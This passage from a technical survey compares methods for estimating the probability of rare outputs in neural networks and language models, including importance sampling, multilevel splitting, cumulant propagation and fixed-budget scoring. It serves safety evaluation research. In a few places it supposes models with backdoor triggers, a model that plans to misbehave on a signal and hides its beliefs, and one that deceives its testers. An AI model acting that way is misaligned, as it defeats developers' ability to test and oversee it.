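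Small ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs have such a cover. A completed search for dominating points proves that every input in the event lies beyond at least one recorded plane, such as the 217 found for the telescope classifier. The inputs beyond each plane have a known probability and are easy to sample, so Owen and colleagues' method can sample from the union of these regions. The only change is that a run returns B/S if the input triggers the network's target and zero otherwise. No value exceeds B, so the gamma scheme takes kB/p runs.

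The number of runs needed depends on how closely the planes fit the event. When all ten inputs must exceed 1, there is a single plane with probability 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, while p is 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. The 388 hits then take about 30 million runs, compared with 38 billion for naive sampling.

The search may never produce a complete cover for a larger network, but even an unfinished search, like the one on the digit classifier, bounds the probability of the part it missed. It finds points in order of distance, so any uncovered part of the event must be at least as far out as the last point found. With a few inputs, the probability of being that far out may be negligible compared with p. But for a 28-by-28 image, which has 784 inputs, typical noise already has a length of about 28 standard deviations, so the bound is useless unless the search has gone beyond that distance.

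For a language model, the developer would have to prove that no prompt outside the cover produces the target. With 10⁶⁰ prompts, checking them one at a time is impossible. The cover would also have to be small. If p is 10⁻⁸ and the budget is 65,536 runs, getting 388 hits requires C to be at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, so the proof would have to exclude all but about two prompts in a million, weighted by probability.

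A sequence of nested covers can require far fewer samples. Huber describes a product estimator that starts with all inputs and shrinks to the event in stages, estimating at each stage what fraction of one set lies in the next. With eight stages and a fraction of one tenth at each, p is 10⁻⁸. If each stage uses m independent samples, the relative variance is (1 + 9/m)⁸ − 1, so about 7,200 samples per stage, or 58,000 in all, give a relative error of 10%. This calculation assumes exact, independent samples from every set. Multilevel splitting on a network also works through nested sets in stages, but its copied inputs are correlated and may never reach a separate part of the next set, so the variance formula no longer applies.

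## Taking the limit in network width instead of rarity

At a fixed probability, doing much better than naive sampling requires information about inputs that the sampler has not reached. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, hopes to get that information from the network's weights. Its researchers still compare estimators by how their errors scale, but they vary the network's width (the number of neurons in each layer) or the amount of computation the estimator may use, rather than the rarity of the event.

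### The matching sampling principle

The talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) presents the central idea as a bold conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate it at least as well. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but roughly it means that the algorithm must deduce its estimate from the structure of the network, and may not assume that inputs it hasn't tried behave like those it has. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, a rough argument suggests an average output of zero, and all 100 inputs tried so far return 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator with no further explanation for these outputs would estimate 100/2ⁿ.

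Hilton argues that sampling is a blind search, so anyone who understands the network's structure should be able to search at least as well. The structure may be very hard to find, as with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Under the principle, the estimator therefore receives advice, a string of bits that describes the structure.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a fuller statement. The network M takes a context c and a random input x. For every architecture there should be one estimator that works for all possible weights, given suitable advice no longer than a constant times the length of the weights. For a tolerance ε, the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

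average over c of (estimate − E[M(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var[M(c, x)],

where the mean and variance are over x. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of naive sampling with 1/ε² runs.

The contexts are there to exclude the constant estimator, because a short string of advice can't list the answers for a great many contexts.

The tolerance can also be built into the network by defining a larger network that runs the original on m inputs and averages the results. Matching a single run of the larger network is equivalent to matching m runs of the original, so the allowed computation becomes another measure of network size.

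For rare events, matching the error of naive sampling is a weak requirement. N runs of naive sampling have an expected squared error of about p/N. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below about 1/N. At p = 10⁻⁸ with 65,536 runs, the relative error is about 3,900% for naive sampling and 100% for always returning zero. An estimator can therefore match naive sampling without providing any information about how rare the event is.

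The Center's researchers expect that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured networks. In their example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. The researchers hope, but have not proved, that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would beat it on trained ones.

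### Propagating cumulants through a network

The most developed results concern problems drawn at random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers intersections of random half-spaces, random logical formulas and permanents of random matrices. For neural networks, the main work is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies an activation function, such as a ReLU, to every neuron. In this paper, every layer has width n, the weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/n, and the inputs are n independent standard normal variables. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over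 random inputs.

It does this by tracking cumulants, which summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from it. The user chooses the highest order K to track. For K = 2, the algorithm carries a vector of means μ and a covariance matrix Σ through the network:

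1. At a weight matrix W, replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ.
2. At a ReLU layer, treat each neuron's input as normal, and calculate the mean and variance of its output from one-dimensional integrals. Multiply the covariance between neurons i and j by cᵢcⱼ, where cᵢ is the probability that neuron i's input is positive.
3. Repeat until the last layer, and return the means.

The method never runs an input through the network. The first step is exact, so all the error comes from the second. This error is small in a wide random network because each neuron receives a sum of many small contributions, which is close to normal. The covariance between two different neurons is also typically of order 1/√n, so the terms that the second step leaves out are even smaller. Larger values of K add corrections for skewness and other departures from normality but require more computation.

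### What Wu and colleagues proved and measured

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the mean squared error is at most of order 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. The fastest version of their method takes time of order n/ε² to reach a squared error of ε², compared with n²/ε² for naive sampling. The n/ε² result requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some power of 1/n.

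They tested the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion samples per network as the reference. At large widths, the error scaled as 1/nᴷ, as predicted. At width 256 and equal computation, the fastest versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of naive sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, these versions did worse than naive sampling.

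The method's main weakness is that its error grows roughly like the K-th power of the number of hidden layers, whereas the error of naive sampling doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. The comparison with sampling also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the current code is often slower than sampling.

### Rare events at a fixed width

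The theorem bounds the absolute error, which must be 10⁻⁹ or less to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁸ to within 10%. At width 256, ignoring constants, the rate 1/nᴷ guarantees this only when K is at least 8, but the experiments stop at K = 4. A yes-or-no event also involves a threshold, which is not a polynomial.

The measured results are better than this calculation suggests. In a network with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer with a test of whether each neuron's input exceeds 3, and estimated the probability of passing. With K = 3, the method used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Its relative error was below 30% at probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶, where naive sampling would need about six million runs for the same accuracy. It beat all the alternatives down to nearly 2 × 10⁻⁸, but at sufficiently small probabilities no method was much better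 than returning zero. One alternative, which estimated the same cumulants from samples and then applied the same formula at the threshold, did worse, so computing the cumulants from the weights helped.

A simple calculation shows why a method that improves with width can still fail as events get rarer. Let Z be a neuron's input, with mean 0, variance 1, no skewness and a small fourth cumulant κ₄. The first correction to the normal tail gives

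P(Z > t) ≈ P(N > t) + φ(t)·κ₄·(t³ − 3t)/24,

where N is standard normal and φ is its density. In a wide random network κ₄ is of order 1/n, so suppose for illustration that it equals 10/n. At width 256, the correction is about 10% of the normal tail for t = 3, but about 200% for t = 6, so the approximation is no longer reliable. Widening the network to 5,000 neurons brings the correction at t = 6 back to about 10%. At any width, however, a high enough threshold makes the correction large again.

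As the width grows, the network becomes easier to analyse but the threshold stays fixed, so p need not tend to zero. A developer estimating the probability of a rare event instead has a network of fixed width and an event far out in the tail.

### One width, but many random networks

A trained network has one width, just as it has one p, so the objection to limits applies to width too. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that its theorem gives "no guarantee about the performance at any particular width".

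But unlike most rarity families, this one has a large population of problems at each width. One can draw thousands of random networks of width 256 and measure an estimator's average squared error over them. That average involves no limit, and a constant estimator would do badly on it. The theorem then helps explain the measurements and predict results at other widths.

The Center also uses such a population in a contest run with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Each entry estimates the average activations of random networks under a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, and performance on a final set of unseen networks determines the ranking. Any method is allowed, including sampling. In the first phase, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference. The entry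 used the same fixed set of input points for every network, together with faster matrix multiplication. A method can evidently beat random sampling at a given width and budget without analysing the particular network's structure.

### Trained weights

An average over random weights is informative about a particular network only if that network resembles the random ones. Training changes the weights and can make the normal approximation fail badly. Suppose a trained second-layer neuron has a weight of 1 on one first-layer neuron and 0 on all the others, and that first-layer neuron outputs ReLU(X) for a standard normal X. The probability that the second neuron's input exceeds 5 is P(X > 5), or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The K = 2 method correctly finds that the input has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, but it treats the input as normal, which gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. This estimate is more than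 a hundred million times too low, and widening the network doesn't help, because the additional neurons also have zero weight.

Wu and colleagues saw a sign of a much milder problem when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. Their method worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees cover random networks but not partly trained ones.

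The Center's answer is to update the advice throughout training. In a second version of the principle, an "explaining" algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm, takes about as long, and records structure as it forms. The error is then an average over random training seeds as well as contexts, so it covers the networks that the same training procedure could have produced, which are more relevant than random networks. One proposal is for the advice to describe a new distribution of weights, from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. An estimator designed for the average case might then work again.

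Recovering a network's structure may require watching its training. Cryptographers widely believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no practical analysis of the finished weights could recover the structure.

So far this is mostly a plan. The Alignment Research Center has reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. One of its researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

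### Whether good estimates are possible at all

David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Center, doubts that the programme can reach its goal. In *Low Probability Estimation*, part of a series of posts that the Center itself recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, he argues that good estimates of low probabilities are extremely hard to obtain and may be impossible. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words that end with a particular threat. A response could reach that ending through a huge number of unlikely routes, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. He also points to the Center's 2024 experiments on small language models, where its own method did worse than importance sampling.

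Matolcsi wrote before the results on wide random networks, which show that reading the weights can beat sampling for some rare events. Those results don't address his example, because ChatGPT is a trained model. A proof of the matching sampling principle wouldn't address it either, because an estimate of zero already matches sampling when the threat is rare enough.

According to Matolcsi, the Center usually replies that avoiding a catastrophe does not require estimates that are accurate in an absolute sense, only knowing the probability "as well as the model does". A model that plans to misbehave when it sees a certain signal must have some expectation of how often the signal will appear. Matolcsi responds that extracting this expectation is a different problem, because it requires finding out what a model believes when it may not want to reveal it. He expects that most models have no idea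 how often their accidental failures will occur.

His other main objection concerns the inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, and the model's weights may contain no information about it.

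The Alignment Research Center has since proposed to learn such facts from data. An estimator would fit a distribution to real inputs using ordinary statistics, then analyse mechanistically how the model transforms that distribution. The justification is that training might produce a model that deceives its testers, whereas nobody has optimised the outside world to do so. The approach works well in simple cases, such as a normal distribution with one unknown mean. In Matolcsi's example, two occurrences of each property among 10,000 prompts would provide little evidence about how often all three coincide, so the answer would depend mainly on the assumptions built into the fitted distribution.

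## Scoring estimators on a fixed budget against brute-force probabilities

Finite-budget scoring tests estimators by experiment instead of analyzing their behavior as an event's probability approaches zero. A researcher picks rare events whose probabilities can still be measured by brute force, using a very large number of runs. Every estimator then gets the same, much smaller budget, and the researcher compares its estimates with the measured probabilities. The method needs no rarity parameter and allows biased estimators. Wu and Hilton introduced it for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Parulekar and Liu reran their test in July 2026 with a new estimator and a new way of scoring, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

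### The testbed

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They defined eight prompt distributions, each of which draws tokens independently. One produces hexadecimal characters, another Python tokens that end with a colon, and a third random English words. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so only the prompt is random.

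The brute-force probabilities come from running each model on 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counting how often each token had the highest logit. The targets are 256 tokens per model and distribution, picked at random from those with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which makes about 6,000 estimation problems in total. Each estimator had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) forward passes per problem, too few for naive sampling to be useful.

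### How the estimators work

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) samples prompts that trigger the target more often by changing each token's probability. The gradient of the target's logit gives a linear approximation of how much placing a given token at a given position would raise the logit. ITGIS averages this over sampled prompts to get a score s, multiplies the token's original probability by exp(s/T), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The temperature T controls how strongly the scores change the probabilities. Because ITGIS samples each token independently, it does badly when the target depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

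Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead tilts the distribution over whole prompts, multiplying each prompt's probability by exp(target logit/T), which can favour combinations of tokens. MHIS can't sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk converge to the tilted distribution. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* has since proposed a variant with a two-stage acceptance step.

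Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) never looks for a triggering prompt. It works with the vector of activations from which the model computes its logits:

1. Record this vector on n random prompts and rescale the results so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is called whitening.
2. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that makes the target win. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
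3. Combine every part with every remainder, and return the fraction of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

If n is 65,536, there are 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the prompts used to compute the reference values. Sorting the parts avoids checking each combination individually.

QLD treats the part and the remainder as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the model outputs the target exactly when both are unusually large, and each is unusually large on one prompt in 10,000. QLD then estimates the target's probability as 10⁻⁸. The true probability is 10⁻⁴ if both are always large on the same prompts, and zero if they never are. The part and the remainder can be uncorrelated in either case, because correlation is an average over all prompts.

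The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, nevertheless considers this kind of method more promising than importance sampling. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, so an importance sampler would return zero, but anyone can estimate the probability by treating the hash as random.

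Parulekar and Liu added Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which takes the multilevel splitting that Webb and colleagues used on image classifiers and applies it to the same activations. It models each whitened coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. It starts from 2,000 recorded activations and uses the margin as the score. At each stage, it keeps roughly the best 40% and moves copies of them in 900 small random steps. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁸ takes about 20 stages. GA-AMLS estimates the target's probability under the fitted distribution, which can differ from its probability on real prompts, and some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any prompt.

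### The 2024 scores

Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is r − ln r − 1. It is zero for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero.

Because the importance samplers often returned zero, Wu and Hilton transformed each estimate x into axᶜ + b before scoring it. For each method, model and distribution, they chose the a, b and c that minimised the loss on all tokens except the one being scored.

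On this measure, both importance samplers beat QLD at all three model sizes. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. QLD beat a simple baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. That baseline was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. ARC uses the best constant to represent naive sampling, because naive sampling returns zero for nearly every token and the formula turns each zero into b. If the tokens' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the best constant is about 10⁻⁶ and its average loss is about 2.4.

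Parulekar and Liu object that this calibration requires the true probabilities, which a developer doesn't have. It also changes what the score measures. An estimator that is exactly 1,000 times too low on every token gets a perfect score after calibration, and one that always returns zero gets 2.4 instead of infinity. The 2024 ranking therefore shows how well each method separates more likely tokens from less likely ones after removing bias shared across tokens. That is useful, but a developer has to act on the uncorrected estimate. They could fit the formula to tokens common enough to measure, but would then have to assume that it also holds for rarer ones.

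### The 2026 scores and the reversal

Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates. Their loss stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At the symmetric setting, the loss for an estimate that is wrong by a factor of m in either direction is about 2√m + 2/√m − 4, which is 3 for a factor of 10 and 59 for a factor of 1,000. At a harsher setting, which is close to the Itakura–Saito loss, the loss is about 6 for an estimate 1,000 times too high and about 990 for one 1,000 times too low.

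They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD that had made it less accurate. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Loss | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| Symmetric | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| Symmetric | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Harsher on underestimates | 1 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| Harsher on underestimates | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,020 | 20,500 |
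| Harsher on underestimates | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,550 |

The importance samplers ranked first in 2024 but now rank last, largely because they return zero for many of the rarest tokens, which no calibration can fix. Their exact losses mean little because the penalty for a zero depends on the small constant that keeps the loss finite. With the constant used here, the penalty is about 30 for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ but 3,400 for one with probability 10⁻⁵. The samplers also ran at the temperatures chosen for the 2024 experiments, so retuning might improve their results.

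GA-AMLS clearly beats QLD in two of the three comparisons under the symmetric loss, and QLD wins all three under the harsher loss. QLD's estimates are mostly too high. GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the truth but are more scattered, and a few are far too low. This difference can reverse the ranking. Suppose one estimator is 100 times too high on every token, while another is exact on nine tokens in ten and 1,000 times too low on the tenth. The second does better on the symmetric loss (6 against 16) but much worse on the harsher one (99 against 3.6).

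Which estimator wins on a fixed budget depends on which of the two losses the researcher picks, but that choice can be based on how the estimate will be used. For someone deciding whether a model is safe to release, an underestimate is worse, while someone with limited time to investigate alarms may care about both errors equally. The classical criteria also involve such a choice, though less visibly. Yang and colleagues point out that an underestimate adds at most 1 to the squared relative error, while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801. Relative variance therefore penalises overestimates most, although underestimates matter more in a safety assessment.

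On the 2-layer model, the near tie in average loss between GA-AMLS and QLD comes from one distribution. GA-AMLS has a loss of 273 for hexadecimal prompts and an average of 19 for the other seven distributions, where QLD averages 52. The fitted tails seem to cause the high hexadecimal loss. In a check on 12 hexadecimal targets, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 11 when Parulekar and Liu replaced the Student-t distribution with a normal one.

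None of the methods is accurate in absolute terms. At the symmetric setting, the best average is 17, which is what an estimator would get if it were wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token. Typical errors were smaller, since a few very bad estimates dominate the average. But none of these methods would help a developer who wants p to within 10%.

### Errors that relative variance misses

The strongest argument for this kind of scoring comes from a check in which Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 targets. For a typical target, the base-10 logarithm of the GA-AMLS estimate had a standard deviation between runs of at most 0.10, or about 25% of the estimate. For QLD it was at most 0.04. The errors varied far more from token to token, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude for GA-AMLS and 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. Variation between runs accounted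 for at most 1.2% of the total.

Bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency assume that the estimator is unbiased, so they concern only the variation between runs. Anyone who applied them to these two methods by looking at the spread of repeated runs would have missed nearly all of the error, which is clear when the estimates are compared with a known probability.

The score also comes close to what a developer wants to know, which is how far off an estimate is likely to be for one model, given limited computation and a rough idea of how rare the event might be. A test with a fixed model, budget and range of probabilities addresses that question directly. Scoring over many target tokens prevents a constant estimator from winning, as it could on a single problem, and these problems all exist because the tokens belong to the same network. To guard against overfitting, Parulekar and Liu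 settled the design of GA-AMLS on four of the distributions before they ran it on the other four. They tuned it on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which naive sampling can measure.

Other researchers now use the same design for sampled text. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) estimates how many times each of many target phrases appears in a model's output. With 4,000 samples, its estimator reaches a relative error of 20% or less for 80% of the phrases, while naive sampling does so for 11% of them. However, the estimator needs more computation than naive sampling for some common phrases.

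Yang and colleagues report a 95% error, meaning that 95% of repeated estimates are off by no more than that many orders of magnitude. They avoid the average squared error because importance samplers occasionally produce huge overestimates, which a hundred repetitions may miss. In their illustration, the estimator with the larger squared error over a million repetitions appears to have the smaller one over a hundred. Their method retrains the model to produce the target more often and corrects for this with importance weights. With 128 samples, it had an average 95% error of about 1.2 orders of magnitude on single-token events in GPT-2 with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.

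### Noise in the reference probabilities

The reference values themselves come from naive sampling and are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ has about four expected hits in 2³² prompts, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. The error falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷.

Token selection adds a bias, because the test included only tokens with a measured probability of at least 10⁻⁹, which means at least five hits. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ gets five or more hits about 7% of the time, and its reference value is then more than twice its true probability. A perfect estimator would appear to underestimate the probability of such tokens.

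Parulekar and Liu reply that the noise is small compared with the errors they want to compare. Even for tokens with only five hits, it is about 0.2 orders of magnitude, while the estimators' errors vary by 0.6 or more. The noise can still matter when two methods are close. After they removed the tokens with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at the symmetric setting, partly because its advantage is mainly on rarer tokens. But it beat QLD on all three models for tokens with 50 to 200 hits, whose reference values are accurate to about 14% or better, so noise cannot explain the whole advantage.

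Better reference values are possible for some events. Yang and colleagues computed theirs by summing next-token probabilities, and for the rarest events the estimated relative errors are 0.7% for GPT-2 and 1.3% for the larger Gemma-2. The method depends on the model sampling its output tokens. If the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, each prompt counts only as a hit or a miss.

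### Whether the budgets were equal

The 2026 results don't compare the estimators at equal budgets. On the 2-layer model, one GA-AMLS estimate takes about 400 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD. Parulekar and Liu estimate that GA-AMLS does 800 to 1,000 times as much arithmetic as QLD. It also does about 40 times as much as MHIS.

These figures allow a comparison with naive sampling that the paper does not make. The operation count for ITGIS implies that a forward pass of the 2-layer model takes about 3.5 × 10⁸ operations. A GA-AMLS estimate takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, the equivalent of more than eight million forward passes. With that many passes, naive sampling has a relative error of about 11% at p = 10⁻⁵ and 35% at 10⁻⁶, far lower than the error of GA-AMLS. The same random prompts can also be used to estimate the probability of every target token. Running GA-AMLS on all 256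 targets of a distribution takes about half as much arithmetic as the 4.3 billion forward passes that produced the reference values.

GA-AMLS can still be worthwhile for a developer interested in a single target. At p = 10⁻⁸, eight million random prompts would probably contain no hit, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred is more useful than finding no hits. But its lead over QLD at the symmetric setting was not measured at equal computation.

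Sample counts also leave out the computation a method uses for training. Yang and colleagues tested the event that three common words appear in a given order, which has a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻³. Their method needed 12 times fewer samples than naive sampling to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, but about 59 times more computation once training was included. For a similar event with a probability of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, it needed 35 times less computation than naive sampling, including training.

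### One set of tokens, models and budgets

The remaining objection is that a ranking at 2¹⁶ forward passes may not hold at 2²⁴, because the methods have different kinds of error. With enough samples, an importance sampler that can reach every triggering prompt converges on the true probability. QLD converges on the value implied by its independence assumption, which can differ from the true probability. Since its repeated runs already agree closely, more samples would hardly improve it.

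A score also applies only to the particular program tested, not to its whole class of methods. ARC acknowledges that its importance samplers were fairly simple and that more advanced ones, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better. It didn't try them because it was more interested in methods like QLD.

The test problems are also very different from the failures that motivated the work. Tokens in real prompts are not independent, and a developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. The dangerous cases are more likely to involve long responses or a series of actions. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their results hold for modern models, which are far larger.

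A defender can answer that the protocol is more general than any one set of results, because a developer can repeat the experiment with the model, prompts and budget that matter instead of trusting a ranking from a 4-layer transformer. But estimating a probability p by brute force with 10% accuracy takes 100/p runs, so with ten million runs of a large model, a developer can check estimators only on events with probabilities of about 10⁻⁵ or more.

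## Whether asymptotic efficiency predicts performance on a real network

If developers could use a proof about the limit to predict which estimator will do well on an actual network, they would have less need to score estimators by experiment. The best way to check is to look at problems where someone has both proved how a sampler behaves in the limit and measured its accuracy. Bai and colleagues collected several such problems, including one with a trained image classifier, and found samplers that fail the classical criterion but work well. Other samplers perform badly, including some that pass the criterion and some that fail it.

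### Inefficient samplers that worked

The classifier has two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. Its training data came from MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and it labels about 95% of test images correctly. Bai and colleagues took one correctly classified image, added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its 784 pixels, and estimated the probability that the noise changes the predicted digit. They varied σ from 0.1 to 0.2 and used 1/σ² as the rarity parameter.

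They had stopped searching for dominating points after a week, with 100 found, so they could not build a mixture over all the dominating points. Instead, they compared mixtures of 1 to 41 points, using 100,000 samples for each estimate, and proved that the single-point sampler is not asymptotically efficient.

In the experiment, the estimates were nearly the same whatever the number of points, and they agreed with naive estimates from ten million samples wherever the event was common enough for naive sampling to work. Adding points tended to widen the confidence intervals.

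A second experiment allowed a comparison with the full mixture. A random walk takes ten normally distributed steps, and the event is that its running total exceeds a fixed level at least once. Each of the ten steps supplies one dominating point. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per step and 10,000 samples, the results were:

| Dominating points used | Estimate of p, × 10⁻⁸ (95% interval) |
|---|---|
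| 1 | 9.15 ± 0.52 |
| 2 | 9.63 ± 0.52 |
| 5 | 9.68 ± 0.80 |
| 10 | 9.23 ± 1.12 |

A run with ten million samples gave 9.51. Only the mixture of all ten points has been proved asymptotically efficient, and the single-point sampler has been proved not to be. Yet the mixture would need between four and five times as many samples to get an interval as narrow as the single-point sampler's. The mixture draws a tenth of its samples around each point, but the half-space at the most likely point contains 85% of the probability, and the tenth point adds a share of about 10⁻⁴⁴. At a standard deviation of 0.22, however, the single-point sampler had the wider interval.

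### Variance from samples that nobody draws

Bai and colleagues explain the mismatch with an event made of two intervals. Let N be standard normal, let the event be N > t or N < −2t, and sample from N(t, 1). Shrinking the noise is the same as raising t. The second moment is

E[Z²] = exp(t²)·P(N > 2t) + exp(t²)·P(N > t),

where the second term comes from the lower interval and is by far the larger.

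At t = 5, p is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and sampling from N(5, 1) gives a relative variance of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, compared with 3.5 million for naive sampling. By the variance formula, a relative error of 10% would require 2.5 × 10¹⁹ runs. But nearly all of this variance comes from draws below −10, which occur about four times in 10⁵¹ runs. Without those draws, the relative variance is 5.7, so 10,000 runs give a relative error of 2.4%. The resulting estimate omits the lower interval, which contributes a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of p.

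The same thing happens in more dimensions. Suppose the noise is centred on the origin and the sampler on the nearest failing input a. The second moment is exp(|a|²/σ²) times the probability of the event if the noise were centred on −a, so the sampler is asymptotically efficient only if every part of the event is at least 2|a| from −a. In the example, −a is −5 and the lower interval begins at −10, which is 5 away instead of the required 10. An image classifier may well have decision boundaries on several sides of an image, and even a small pocket of failing inputs within 2|a| of −a would make the sampler asymptotically inefficient, however improbable the pocket is.

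### Probabilistic efficiency

The relaxed criterion that Bai and colleagues base on this observation comes in two versions. For an estimate p̂ from n runs and a failure probability ε, let δ be the smallest number for which

P(|p̂ − p| > δp) ≤ ε.

An estimator is *strongly probabilistically efficient* if δ tends to zero for every ε while n grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. The *weak* version only requires δ to stay below 1 in the limit. Every asymptotically efficient estimator meets the strong version. A sampler centred only on the nearest failing input also meets it if that input is unique and the event has finitely many dominating points. The single-point sampler for the digit classifier is an example.

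Both versions are limits, but the proofs rest on an inequality that holds at one noise level. Split the event into a main part with probability p₁ and a remainder with probability p₂. Let v₁ be the relative variance for the main part alone, and q₂ the chance that a single draw lands in the remainder. Then, if nq₂ is below ε, the relative error is at most

√(v₁/(n(ε − nq₂))) + p₂/p

with probability at least 1 − ε. For the two intervals at t = 5, with 10,000 runs and ε = 0.05, this guarantees an error of at most 11%. In the limit, p₂/p and nq₂ both vanish, and so does the information about how large they are for the problem at hand.

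On the classifier these quantities were not small, at least for the obvious split, in which Bai and colleagues took the main part to be everything beyond the plane through the nearest point. The remainder then held about 20% of p, and just under 1% of the sampler's draws landed there, or about 90 out of 10,000. The sampler was therefore accurate partly because it reached regions it was not aimed at. To apply their theorem, the researchers had to move those regions into the main part, so that the remainder held only failing inputs within 2|a| of −a. These inputs had negligible probability, and no draw reached them.

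An estimate that gets a fifth of its value from 1% of its draws depends on a few large weights, which made the confidence intervals less reliable. At noise levels from σ = 0.18 to 0.2, the single-point sampler's nominal 95% intervals from 10,000 samples contained the true value only 87% to 89% of the time. With 100 dominating points, coverage was between 93% and 95%. The single-point sampler also reached 95% at σ = 0.17, but the reference value there is uncertain by about 5%.

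In theory, the intervals' coverage should be at least 95% in the limit. For the single-point sampler on the random walk, coverage was 93% at a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴, fell to 89% at 3 × 10⁻⁹ and recovered to 95% only at 6 × 10⁻²⁶. Over most of the range a developer might care about, coverage moved further from its limiting behaviour as the event became rarer.

### When the neglected part matters

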